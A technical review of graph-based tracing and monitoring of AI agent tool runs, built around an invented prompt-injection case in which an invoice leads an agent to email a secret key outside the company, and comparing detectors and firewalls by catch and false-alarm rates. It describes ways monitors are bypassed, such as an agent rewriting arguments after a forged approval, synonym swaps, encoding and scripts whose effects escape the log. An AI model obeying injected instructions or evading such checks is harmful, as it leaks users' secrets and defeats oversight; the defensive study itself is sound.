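AgentTrails, by Wu and colleagues, separates strong evidence for a link from weak evidence. Its graph alternates between tool calls and the things they used or produced, much as the W3C model does. The program first draws a link wherever a later call's arguments contain an exact identifier from an earlier result, such as a file name, path or web address. It then collects weaker matches, such as shared search terms or column names, and stores them only as candidate links. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph. The program rejects any change that refers to a nonexistent node, violates chronological order or doesn't fit the graph's format.

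These checks can't show that a proposed link is real. A link from .env to the email for finance would pass all of them even if it were wrong. But AgentTrails keeps exact links, candidate links and the model's edits distinct, so a reviewer can decide how much to trust each one. The accuracy of the links is not yet clear. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct dependency edges by hand in ten runs, but they describe the results so far only as promising.

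*AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on a language model and compensates for this by linking every node and edge to lines in the log. The program numbers the lines, and a language model extracts part of the graph from one stretch of the log at a time. The program then merges the parts and removes duplicates. Nodes can be agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs or humans. Edges have types such as "consumed by", "uses", "produces" and "delivers to". A user can select a node or edge and press a button to see the exact lines that justify it beside the graph.

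This makes a false edge easy to catch. If the model had linked .env to the summary for finance, a reviewer could open the lines and see that the summary contains nothing from the file. A missing edge is harder to notice because there is nothing to click on. None of the relations that Wu, Cho and colleagues describe links one tool's result directly to a later call that used it. Their graph would record the invoice and the text of .env as inputs that the agent consumed, and both emails as outputs of its tasks, so a reviewer would still have to work out which input went into which email.

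### Merging many runs into one graph

An analyst with hundreds of runs of the same task can merge their graphs to see what they have in common. Lining the runs up by position doesn't work, because agents repeat calls, skip steps and change the order. AgentTrails instead compares calls by five features: the tool, the structure of the inputs and outputs, the neighbours in the graph, the original sources that the call traces back to, and keywords. The similarity of two calls is

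S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

where each s compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1. The program groups similar calls into one node, merges the edges between them, and records how many runs support each node and edge.

Suppose a company merges 100 invoice runs into one graph. In 98 of them, the agent lists the folder, reads an invoice and emails finance. In the other two, it also opens another file and sends a second email. The merged graph has a main path that all 100 runs follow and a side branch that only two take. The side branch is a sensible place to look for problems.

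The theft and the harmless errand would probably share that branch, though. If each weight is 0.2 and the two final emails match on everything except keywords, their similarity is at least 0.8. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to open the branch and read the labels. Wu and colleagues say the weights still need proper tuning, and they have not tested AgentTrails on very long runs or large collections.

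Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, merge runs of robots in a different way, using embeddings and no dependency edges. The robot's own control network supplies an embedding for each moment of a run. The researchers average these over short windows, compress them to fewer dimensions and sort the windows into a chosen number of clusters, which they call behaviours. Neighbouring windows in the same cluster become a single segment, so a long run turns into a short sequence such as "grasp bowl, place on tray, success". A vision-language model writes the captions. All the sequences then form one graph, in which the edge from behaviour u to behaviour v has the weight

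w(u→v) = (times v came directly after u) / (times anything came directly after u)

Multiplying these weights can give a nonzero probability to a path that no robot took. Suppose a robot takes a bowl from the top shelf in 50 runs, which all succeed, and from the bottom shelf in 50 runs, which all fail. Every run passes through "place on tray", so the edges from there to success and to failure each have a weight of 0.5. The path from the start through the top shelf to failure then has a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, although no run followed it. The calculation assumes that the next behaviour depends only on the current one (a first-order Markov assumption).

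Bauer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a prefix tree as an alternative. Runs share a branch of the tree only while their histories are identical, so top-shelf failures would correctly get a probability of zero, but the tree grows with every new ordering of behaviours. Bauer and colleagues also colour each node by the share of runs through it that succeeded, which would identify the bottom shelf as the problem in either version.

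The same error could cause a false alarm about an office agent. If some runs open .env and then email a colleague, and others open a template and then email a customer, a shared "write email" node creates a path from .env to the customer.

The behaviours are also approximate. Bauer and colleagues compared their segments with subtasks estimated from when the robot's gripper opened and closed. When they counted only segments that overlapped closely, the best version had an F1 of 0.26. The number of clusters is a choice too, and it strongly affects what the graph looks like.

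### What a person can see in a graph

In the log of the invented run, the summary the user asked for (step 4) comes between reading the key (step 3) and emailing it out (step 5). The graph separates the requested work, which has the edge 2→4, from the theft, which has the edges 2→3, 3→5 and 2→5. A reviewer who follows the edges backwards from the suspicious email reaches .env and the invoice without reading step 4. This saves almost no reading in a run of five steps, but in a run of 200, only ten steps might lead to a particular email.

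In a physics example from Wu and colleagues, an agent calculates a frequency of the hydrogen atom. In the AgentTrails graph, several independent quantities feed into one constant. The constant feeds two energy calculations, which lead to the answer. The log contains the same calls, but related ones may be far apart. In another example, on gene data, the highest-scoring run forms a direct path from the data to the result, while lower-scoring runs have extra calls outside that path.

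A graph can also show that the agent never used a result, such as when no edge leads out of a safety check's output. In a log, the check would appear among the other steps and look reassuring. But if the edges come from matching text, an edge may be missing only because the agent paraphrased the result.

Bauer and colleagues tested whether such graphs help people. Eighteen participants studied 60 runs of each of three robot tasks and decided which new training examples would improve the robot most. They used the graph for one task and videos for another, then chose between the two for the last task, where 16 of them chose the graph. They rated time pressure 40% lower and effort 38% lower with the graph than with the videos. Their decisions were about equally good with either, and they were about equally confident in them. Bauer and colleagues say that the graph made the analysis faster, but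 this evidence is from ratings, not measured times. The benefit could also be smaller for tool-using agents, because text logs are easier to search than videos.

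## How do tool-use graphs flag a dangerous run?

The graphs of the invented run and its twin have the same shape, so a detector needs more information to tell them apart. It can label the nodes with terms such as "secret" and "outside" and forbid certain flows between them. Or it can learn from past runs what the agent normally does and flag any departure.

### Labels and forbidden flows

Security engineers call the first method information-flow control. Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which limits where it may go, and a trust label, which limits what it may influence. Destinations also have labels, such as "inside the company" or "outside the company".

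The labels then pass along the dependency edges. Each step takes the strictest secrecy label and the lowest trust label among the earlier results it used. An email that contains one secret and ten ordinary facts therefore counts as secret, and a letter that combines a trusted template with an untrusted invoice counts as untrusted.

In the invented run, the company's own folder counts as trusted, but the invoice is untrusted because it comes from a supplier. The file at step 3 also becomes untrusted, because its name came from the invoice.

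| Step | Labels in the invented run | Labels in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List folder | Ordinary, trusted | Ordinary, trusted |
| 2. Read invoice | Ordinary, untrusted | Ordinary, untrusted |
| 3. Read second file | **Secret**, untrusted | Ordinary, untrusted |
| 4. Email the summary | Ordinary, untrusted, to inside | Ordinary, untrusted, to inside |
| 5. Send second email | **Secret**, untrusted, to **outside** | Ordinary, untrusted, to inside |

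Three possible rules give very different results:

| Rule | Steps flagged in the invented run | Steps flagged in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data must not go outside | 5 | None |
| Untrusted data must not choose a file or a recipient | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Untrusted data must not reach any email | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |

Only the secrecy rule distinguishes the two runs, but it stops the theft at the last moment, when the key is already in the agent's prompt. The rule about files and recipients would stop the theft at step 3, but it would also block the harmless errand. The last rule forbids the summary that the user asked for.

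The secrecy rule works here because someone labelled .env as secret and the address as outside, and because the graph contains the edge from step 3 to step 5. If the key had been in an unlabelled file called notes.txt, the rule would have flagged nothing.

### A language model that finds the edges

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method while the agent is running. It treats the trace as a program and builds three graphs from it. The control-flow graph contains the order of events and links each choice of tool to the prompt or result that led to it. The data-flow graph leaves out the model's thoughts, adds files and databases, and shows where each argument came from. The third, a program dependence graph like the one Ferrante and colleagues proposed for compilers, combines the two kinds of dependency.

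AgentArmor gives a tool's name and each of its arguments separate nodes. In step 5 of the invented run, the choice to send an email and the address both depend on the invoice, while the text depends on .env. An analyst can therefore see that the attacker controlled the action and the recipient, and that the secret came from .env.

A language model finds these dependencies. For each new action, it receives the agent's written thought and the earlier prompts and results, then identifies which of those prompts and results contributed to the action. It can find links that text matching would miss because the agent paraphrased the source.

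AgentArmor uses two registries to add facts missing from the log. The tool registry describes side effects, such as the local folder created when an agent copies a code repository. The data registry lists secrecy and trust levels for files and web addresses. AgentArmor blocks a call if it would send data to a place with a lower secrecy level or feed untrusted data into something that requires more trust.

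The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel that places injections in the material the agent reads. Progent, one of the defences in the comparison, restricts tool use with a policy for each task. CaMeL writes a program for the task and controls how data moves through it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
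| None | 41% | 73% | |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% | 20.9 s |
| Progent | 2% | 64% | 11.2 s |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% | 46.7 s |

In this comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it failed about a third of the tasks that an unprotected agent could complete. AgentArmor caused almost no such failures, but it responds to an attack by stopping the whole run, so the user's task fails too. In a larger test with nine kinds of attack and GPT-4o as the agent, the completion rate was 72% without attacks and 48% under attack.

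In that test, AgentArmor caught 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded, with a false-positive rate of 2%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 95.75% and 2.6%.) With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it caught 85%, with a false-positive rate of 8%. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, even the 93% and 2% rates would mean about 21 false alarms for every attack caught.

Building the graphs took 70% of the runtime and 13,609 tokens, because a language model has to read so much of the run. Relying on this model is also a security weakness. It reads the attacker's text to find the dependencies, so an attacker could try to mislead it as well as the agent. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their system insensitive to adaptive attacks, but elsewhere acknowledge that errors in the model's reasoning leave room for a bypass. All nine attacks in the test address the agent, so the test doesn't show whether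 the system would withstand an attack addressed to the model that finds the dependencies.

### Exact matching and recorded approval

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes its decisions without language models. It checks separately whether someone authorised an action and where the action's data came from.

AGATE accepts only the operator's settings and approval events from the harness as authorisation, so a claim in a document that the user approved an action doesn't authorise it. An approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the user approved the email to finance, the agent couldn't use that approval to write to another address. Even when the agent has permission to use a tool, the call must still pass the data check.

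For the data check, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments from the material the agent reads. When a call would cross a protected boundary, it looks for those fragments in the parts of the call that carry data. In the invented run, the key in the second email would match .env, and AGATE could deny the call. An operator could also list .env as a protected path to stop the run at step 3.

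A 12-character fragment is short enough that ordinary work can also produce a match. The supplier's name in the invented run, "Harlow Paper", has 12 characters, so the summary for finance could match the invoice. The operator would need to declare finance an acceptable destination for such data.

False denials were common in the tests. AGATE denied at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight denials involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied a rule in the configuration. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

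An agent bypassed AGATE in a mailbox task where a forged note claimed that the user had approved permanent deletion. AGATE denied one call because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later call to the simulated deletion tool went through. Encoding the key might also have worked, because the tested version did not decode common formats, although the design includes that step.

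The paper gives no overall detection rate. In 12 business scenarios, the agent made the target call in all 12 on a platform where AGATE could only record its findings, and in two on a platform where AGATE could block calls. Those two were the mailbox bypass and a legitimate message. The comparison provides very little evidence of how many attacks AGATE stopped, because the instruction that carried the scenario's content reached the agent only on the platform without blocking. The researchers also did not measure the delay AGATE adds to a live call.

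### Secrets that the user wants sent

A user might ask the agent to send the key in .env to an outside contractor. The graph would again contain an edge from a secret to an outside email, so the secrecy rule would block a legitimate request.

The trust labels can help here because the user's request specifies both the file and the address in the contractor's case, while the invoice specifies both in the theft. An operator could therefore allow a secret to leave only if trusted data specified both the secret and the recipient. This rule permits the contractor's email and stops the theft.

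AgentArmor can fail when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file called landlord-notices.txt and follow its instructions precisely, and the attacker's injection is in the same file. AgentArmor trusts the file by default because the user said to follow it. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite such cases to explain why AgentArmor caught only 40% of successful attacks in the category of plain, direct commands. Attacks in this category succeeded only 4% of the time without AgentArmor and 2% with it. An operator can make AgentArmor refuse all instructions found in files, which catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate tasks.

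A defence can also ask a person to decide. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) reports a test with 38 harmless cases in which the owner had authorised a change or action that involved protected data. Three of the defences tested sent every case to a person for review. The paper's own system, TokenWall, sent none and let 37 of the 38 (97.4%) proceed. The sample is small, but it shows why a low false-alarm rate can be misleading: a defence that refers every case to a person may never block a legitimate transfer, but it leaves all the judging to the reviewer.

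### Paths through several agents

The theft would be harder to trace if one agent read the invoices and another sent the emails. The first agent might tell the second to "send this reference to this address". The second agent's log would then contain a string and an address, but no mention of .env or the invoice.

*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds such paths from the agents' plans, messages to each other and tool logs. If the graph includes the message as a node, the secrecy label can pass from .env through the first agent to the second agent's email. The trust label must follow the same path. If every message from a fellow agent were labelled trusted, the injection would lose its untrusted label when the first agent passed it on.

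SafeFlow uses a language model to annotate intentions, plan and reconstruct the context. Because the model's outputs can vary between runs, two executions of the same workflow may get different verdicts. The remaining steps always give the same result once the labels and the reconstruction are fixed.

### Learning which tools normally follow each other

A detector that learns from normal runs doesn't need a list of secrets. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of normal runs from the tool calls, their arguments and their results.

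TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. A tool may lead only to tools on the next level down, and tools on the same level may run in any order. In a simulated clinic, the agent uses two tools to analyse the patient's symptoms, then calls a tool for each suitable department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. TraceAegis splits that patient's run into two units, one ending at orthopaedics and the other at psychiatry, so it doesn't matter which department the agent called first.

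A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. For example, the profile might link knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if the conditions for a familiar one don't hold, as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

The test data came from the clinic and a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from each. Half of the abnormal runs used tools in an unfamiliar order, and the rest used a familiar order but got the details wrong. The false-positive rates below are inferred from the published scores, which fit a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent.

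| Detector | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 76% | 52% | 35% | 1% |
| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

The profile helped both models catch more, but the smaller one raised so many false alarms that it would be unusable. The levels contributed more than the conditions. With DeepSeek-V3, removing the levels cut F1 from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the conditions cut it to 0.908.

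Runs with a familiar order but wrong details most resemble the invented run, which uses the same tools as its twin. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 148 of the 150 such runs in the clinic, while the model alone caught 113. Such conditions are easy to learn in a clinic, though, because it has 18 departments and symptoms point fairly clearly to one or two of them. An office assistant has far more reasons to open a file or write to someone.

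TraceAegis's levels would also misrepresent the theft, because the method treats tools on the same level as independent. Steps 2 and 3 of the invented run both use the file-reading tool, and the injection worked because reading the file in step 2 caused the agent to read another in step 3.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 deliberately disturbed runs. In one run, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. No single step looked malicious, but the order was wrong. The test covered only detection, so it doesn't show how often TraceAegis would interrupt the agent's normal work.

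### Compiling normal runs into an automaton

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds a deterministic finite automaton from normal runs. From each state in the automaton, a tool call leads to exactly one next state or to none. If it leads to none, the paper's firewall, Praetor, blocks the call.

A state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it. Praetor builds the states from verified harmless runs and discards any state with too few observations (fewer than three by default). It also limits the tools' arguments. Numbers must lie within the observed range plus a small margin, some values must exactly match an entry on a list, and other text must have an embedding close to those of texts seen before.

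Whether Praetor would stop the invented run depends on what the agent did during training. The table considers only the order of the tools.

| Normal runs in the training data | Invented run | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| List, read, send | Blocked at step 3 | Blocked at step 3 |
| Also list, read, read, send | Blocked at step 5 | Blocked at step 5 |
| Also errands like the twin | Allowed | Allowed |

If a theft and a legitimate errand use the same tools in the same order, that order cannot distinguish them, whichever training runs are chosen. If the agent often runs such errands, only limits on the tools' arguments, such as a list of permitted recipients, can stop the theft.

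The state also includes only recent calls. If the agent made three other calls between reading .env and emailing the key, the state at the time of the email would no longer include the read. Even before then, it would contain only the tool's name, not the file's.

On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor in three structured workflows, compared with 12.8% against Aegis, a firewall that checks each call separately. Across all five scenarios, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Praetor. It made 2.0% of harmless tasks fail. It added only 2.2 milliseconds per call because it does the computationally intensive analysis in advance.

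Dang also generated 1,000 artificial data-theft sequences. Only 14 followed a permitted path, and the limits on arguments stopped all of them. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate at which such sequences get past the limits could be as high as 23%. Replacing words with synonyms got past the limits on text in 18% of attempts, so Dang recommends exact lists for sensitive arguments. For an email agent, such a list amounts to the inside and outside labels of a flow rule.

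### Predicting a violation before it happens

An automaton allows or forbids each move. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) attaches probabilities to the moves, so its monitor can warn about a likely violation several steps ahead.

The analyst chooses a set of true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the analyst marks some states as unsafe. Counts from past runs give the probability of moving from one state to another. In a household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases, and the stove was on in the next state in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%.

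The same method could apply to the office agent. Suppose that, after reading a secret, the agent sends an outside email with probability 0.2, sends an inside email with probability 0.7, and otherwise finishes. After an inside email it sends an outside one with probability 0.1, and otherwise finishes. There are two ways for the secret to leave, so the total risk is

0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

The probability of staying safe is 0.73, so an operator who required at least 0.9 would get an alarm at step 3 of the invented run, two steps before the theft.

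At step 4 the agent emails the summary to finance. The risk falls to 0.1 and the probability of staying safe rises to 0.9, so the alarm would clear just before the key leaves. As with the merged robot graphs, the calculation uses only the current state, "sent an inside email", which doesn't include whether the agent has read a secret. The analyst could add that fact as another statement, but each new statement can double the number of states, and estimating the probabilities then takes more runs.

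If no past agent had emailed a secret outside, simple counting would give that theft a probability of zero, so ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every move the analyst considers possible. With 20 observed secret reads and three possible next states, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4%, and one that occurred four times gets 5/23, or about 22%.

In household tests, ProbGuard put a warning in the agent's prompt when the risk was too high. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it had completed without monitoring. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

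Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. The lead time ranged from 0.01 to 38.66 seconds, depending on the scenario and the threshold, and the shortest would be too short to help a driver.

None of these tests involved stolen data. Checking whether a stove is on is easier than checking whether a string is secret. A written warning may also work less well against an injection than against carelessness, because the agent's prompt would contain both the warning and the attacker's instructions.

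### When normal work changes

A learned profile flags legitimate changes as readily as attacks. If a company began sending invoice summaries to a second department, Praetor could block every such run until someone updated its profile. Even the 2.0% failure rate would mean 100 failed tasks a day at 5,000 runs a day. That rate comes from a test with fairly predictable work, and Dang designed the system for agents with one narrow role and few tools.

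Updating the profile from recent runs is also risky because those runs may include unnoticed attacks. With Praetor's default settings, three undetected thefts could be enough for it to permit the order of tools they used. Dang assumes that the training runs are clean. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relations between tools to the profile but never remove them, so relations added from a bad run stay until someone rebuilds the profile without that run.

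Flow rules work better for new workflows because they allow an unfamiliar order of tools as long as no forbidden flow occurs. But someone still has to label the new files and recipients.

### Effects outside the log

A graph can expose a theft only if the relevant actions appear in it. If the agent wrote a script that opened .env and sent the key to a server, an ordinary log might contain only the command that ran the script. AgentArmor's registry can describe the hidden effects of known tools, but nobody can list in advance the effects of every script an agent might write. Wang, Liu and colleagues also assume that tools behave as described, so the system doesn't protect against a tool that misreports its output.

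Zhang and colleagues found an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished and left no record in the graph. By then, a system that checks calls before they run has already made its decision. In another deployment, after an operator restricted the agent's ability to run commands, the number of attack chains that reached their effect through reading tools rose from three to eight. The researchers did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the increase doesn't prove that attacks moved from one route to the other, but it gives operators a reason to monitor both routes.

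They recommend using AGATE together with controls on the computer itself. If the script had no permission to open .env or connect to an outside server, the theft would fail even though the graph contained no sign of it.

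## Does the graph add anything to content and run length?

Drawing a graph of a run takes text matching, extra logging or a language model, so the links should give a detector information it can't get with less work. A detector can average embeddings of the tool calls' text without any links. It can also use run size, meaning counts such as the number of steps and tool calls. Zavrak compared graphs with text in MCPShield, which detects attacks on agents. Zhao compared graphs with run size in GRADE, using runs that had failed for any reason.

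### How information passes along the links

MCPShield's graph detector is a graph neural network. It starts with one vector per step and updates the vectors in rounds, each time mixing a step's vector with those of the steps linked to it. GraphSAGE, the version with the highest AUROC in Zavrak's comparison of such networks, computes

new hᵢ = σ(W₁hᵢ + W₂ × the average of hⱼ over all steps j linked to step i)

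where hᵢ is the vector of step i, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights that the network learns in training, and σ is a fixed curve that lets it learn more than straight-line relationships. After one round, a step's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. MCPShield uses two rounds. It then joins the average of the step vectors to the highest value in each position, and a small classifier turns the result into a score.

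A toy version shows what the links could contribute. Give each step of the invented run two numbers, one for "contains a secret" and one for "goes outside the company". Step 3, which reads .env, is (1, 0), step 5, which emails the key, is (0, 1), and the others are (0, 0). In each round, a step keeps half of its own vector and adds half of its neighbours' average. Step 5 has links to steps 2 and 3, so after one round it becomes

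½ × (0, 1) + ½ × (0.5, 0) = (0.25, 0.5)

Now take a run with the same steps, except that the outside email contains nothing from .env, so steps 3 and 5 have no link. Step 5 becomes (0, 0.5). After a second round, step 5's "secret" number is 0.28 in the theft and 0.06 in the other run, where a little of the value still reaches it through step 2. Pooling without a graph gives both runs the same result, because each contains one secret and one outside email.

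In practice the text of the two emails would also differ, so a detector might catch the theft without using the links at all.

### The runs behind MCPShield's results

Zavrak tested MCPShield mainly on RAS-Eval, in which agents work on 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. An attack changes the arguments of a tool call, its result, or both. For example, it might replace a file path with one the attacker chose, or change the result of a safety check from true to false. About 82% of the attacks change both.

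ATBench, the collection that Li and colleagues used for TRACES, covers a wider range of problems, including jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections and malicious tools.

| | Harmless runs | Attacked or unsafe runs | Different tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 34 |
| ATBench | 502 | 497 | 2,084 |

The median ATBench run has only two or three tool calls, so a graph can add little. MCPShield always links each call to the next, so in a run of three calls, two rounds are enough for every call's vector to reflect all the others. Text matching could add only one link, between the first call and the third.

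### Text matters far more than links

On RAS-Eval, Zavrak compared graph networks with classifiers that don't use the links. The table gives the average of three repeats. "Tool names and sizes" means the name of each tool, the length of its result and a code number computed from its arguments.

| Information about each step | Classifier | Uses links? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and sizes | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.640 |
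| Text embeddings | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| Text embeddings | GCN, another graph network | Yes | 0.902 |
| Text embeddings | GAT, another graph network | Yes | 0.891 |
| Text embeddings | Small neural network | No | 0.896 |
| Text embeddings | Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| Text embeddings | XGBoost | No | 0.975 |

Adding the text raised GraphSAGE's AUROC by 0.277. The small neural network pools the text embeddings as the graph networks do but skips the rounds of mixing information between linked nodes, so comparing the graph networks with it is the fairest measure of what the links add. GraphSAGE's AUROC was 0.021 higher than the small network's, and GAT's was 0.005 lower.

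These differences are too small to be strong evidence. GraphSAGE's score had a standard deviation of 0.018 across the three repeats. In a separate experiment that divided the tasks into five groups and tested on each in turn, GAT reached 0.944, up from 0.891. Changing how the tasks were divided therefore moved GAT's score by more than twice GraphSAGE's advantage.

XGBoost combines many decision trees, each of which sorts runs through a series of yes-or-no tests on the pooled numbers. It caught 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7%. Choosing a better classifier for the pooled text helped much more than adding a graph.

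The links may still contain something useful. Zavrak didn't give the decision trees any information about them, and didn't test whether the graph networks did worse with false links. MCPShield's matching rule also misses real links, as it did in the invented run, so a network can't use them.

### Where the text isn't enough

Detection was much weaker on ATBench. GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.762, and the best classifier, a random forest (another combination of decision trees), reached 0.784. The random forest caught 61% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 21% of safe ones, so it was right about 70% of the time. TRACES, with its observer model, was right at least 83% of the time, though on a different split of the data. Zavrak attributes the weak result to short runs and subtle attacks.

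RAS-Eval also contains a difficult group. In one of the three repeats, Zavrak counted how many attacks of each kind GraphSAGE caught:

| What the attack changed | Attacks in the test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and result | 527 | 87% |
| Result only | 77 | 82% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 37% |

With only 57 cases, the true rate for attacks on arguments could be from about 25% to 50%, but it is clearly lower than the other two rates. Replacing one file path or email address with another changes the embedding only slightly. MCPShield also embeds only the first 512 characters of each result, so it would leave out the instruction hidden in the last lines of a longer invoice.

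All 3,797 attacked runs come from one agent model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless runs come from eight models. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising how glm-4-flash writes. Zavrak checked whether tool names and sizes identify the model in harmless runs and found that they don't (AUROC 0.41). The text might still identify it, and there are too few harmless runs by glm-4-flash to repeat the whole test on that model alone.

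### When the same task appears in training and testing

RAS-Eval has 4,402 runs of 80 tasks, or about 55 per task. A random split puts runs of the same task in both the training and test sets, so a detector can use what it learned about the task in training. For example, if 95% of the training runs for a database task were attacks, but only 60% of those for an alarm task, a detector could identify the task from its tools and rank the database runs as more suspicious without detecting any attack.

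Zavrak measured this by comparing a random split with a task-disjoint one, in which no task from training appears in the test:

| Information about each step | Random split | Task-disjoint split | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and sizes | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Text embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Tool names and sizes detect attacks well under a random split, but their AUROC is 26 points lower when the tasks are new. The text embeddings lose ten points from a random-split AUROC of 0.992, which would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. An operator who runs the same few tasks every day might legitimately benefit from a detector that remembers them, but a random-split score is weak evidence of how the detector would do on a new task.

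The task-disjoint figures in this table are the ones to compare with other results on RAS-Eval. ATBench has no repeated tasks, so Zavrak split it at random, keeping the proportion of unsafe runs the same in each part.

### Testing the graph against run size

Zhao predicted whether a run had failed, using 3,114 runs from six collections. Two collections cover customer-service agents working with a database (tau-bench and tau2-bench), three cover programming agents (SWE-agent, SWE-Gym and OpenHands), and one covers agents using websites.

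The baseline was a logistic regression on four counts: steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The number of agents never varied within a collection, and the number of decisions followed from the other counts, so the baseline had at most two independent inputs. In three of the collections, its only independent input was the length of the run. Zhao then added GRADE's four measures of the dependency graph (density, depth, blast and audit), each divided by the number of steps. The gains below are calculated from unrounded scores.

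| Collection | AUROC, run size | With the real graph | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | +0.046 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | +0.085 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | +0.142 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | −0.004 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | −0.015 |
| Websites | 0.765 | 0.756 | −0.009 |

The graph helped on three collections and hurt slightly on the other three. But the gains can have other causes, because graph measures may depend on run length even after they are divided by it.

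### Why linking every earlier step restates run length

Under GRADE's full-history assumption, each step used every earlier one. Step 1 then has no incoming links, step 2 has one, step 3 has two, and step n has n − 1. The total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)

Writing the same sum backwards underneath gives n columns that each add up to n − 1. The two sums together come to n(n − 1), so one of them is n(n − 1)/2. A run of 100 steps therefore has 4,950 links, whatever the agent did.

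GRADE's measures also depend only on n. Density is (n − 1)/2. Depth, blast and audit are each (n − 1)/n, because the longest chain passes through every step, the first step has links to all the later ones, and the last step has links from all the earlier ones.

Yet on SWE-Gym this uninformative graph raised the AUROC to 0.828, higher than the real graph did. The baseline assumes that each extra step changes the log-odds of failure by the same amount. The uninformative graph supplies 1/n, which lets the model fit a curve because it falls by 0.05 between 10 and 20 steps but by only 0.0009 between 100 and 110. A graph in which each step uses only the previous step also supplies 1/n, and it reached an AUROC of 0.827.

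Zhao then gave the baseline 1/n and log n as inputs, and the real graph's gain on SWE-Gym fell from +0.142 to −0.006. This had been the largest gain in the study, and it seems to have come from the graph encoding run length.

### The two remaining gains

SWE-agent's 600 runs cover only 35 tasks, and the agent never succeeded on 30 of them. When Zhao split the data so that no task appeared in both the training and test sets, the gain from adding the graph fell from +0.085 to −0.011. Tool names similarly lost their value in MCPShield when its training and test sets shared no tasks.

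On tau-bench the gain shrank from +0.046 to +0.028 under the same change, and it didn't disappear when the baseline included curved functions of run length. This is the study's best evidence that the graph predicts failure within a collection, but it is still uncertain. By resampling the tasks, Zhao estimated that the original gain could be anywhere from −0.005 to +0.100. Adding counts to the baseline, such as how many times the agent read and wrote data, cut the gain to +0.018, and with more flexible classifiers it became slightly negative.

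### Counterfeit links

Even a real gain might come from the number of links and not from which steps they connect. To test this, Zhao built counterfeit graphs in which each step depends on as many earlier steps as in the real graph, but on randomly chosen ones. One possible counterfeit of the invented run looks like this:

| Step | Earlier steps it really used | Earlier steps in the counterfeit |
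|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |

The counterfeit has lost the link from .env to the email with the key. Density stays at 1.0 and audit at 0.4 because both depend only on how many earlier steps each step uses, which this kind of rewiring can't change. Depth falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and blast rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The test therefore covers only half of GRADE's measures.

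Zhao preregistered the prediction that real graphs would do better than counterfeits, but the average difference in AUROC across the six collections was −0.0003. The largest lead for the real graph was about 0.01, on tau-bench, where roughly 9% of 200 counterfeits did at least as well. With six collections tested, a lead like that could easily arise by chance.

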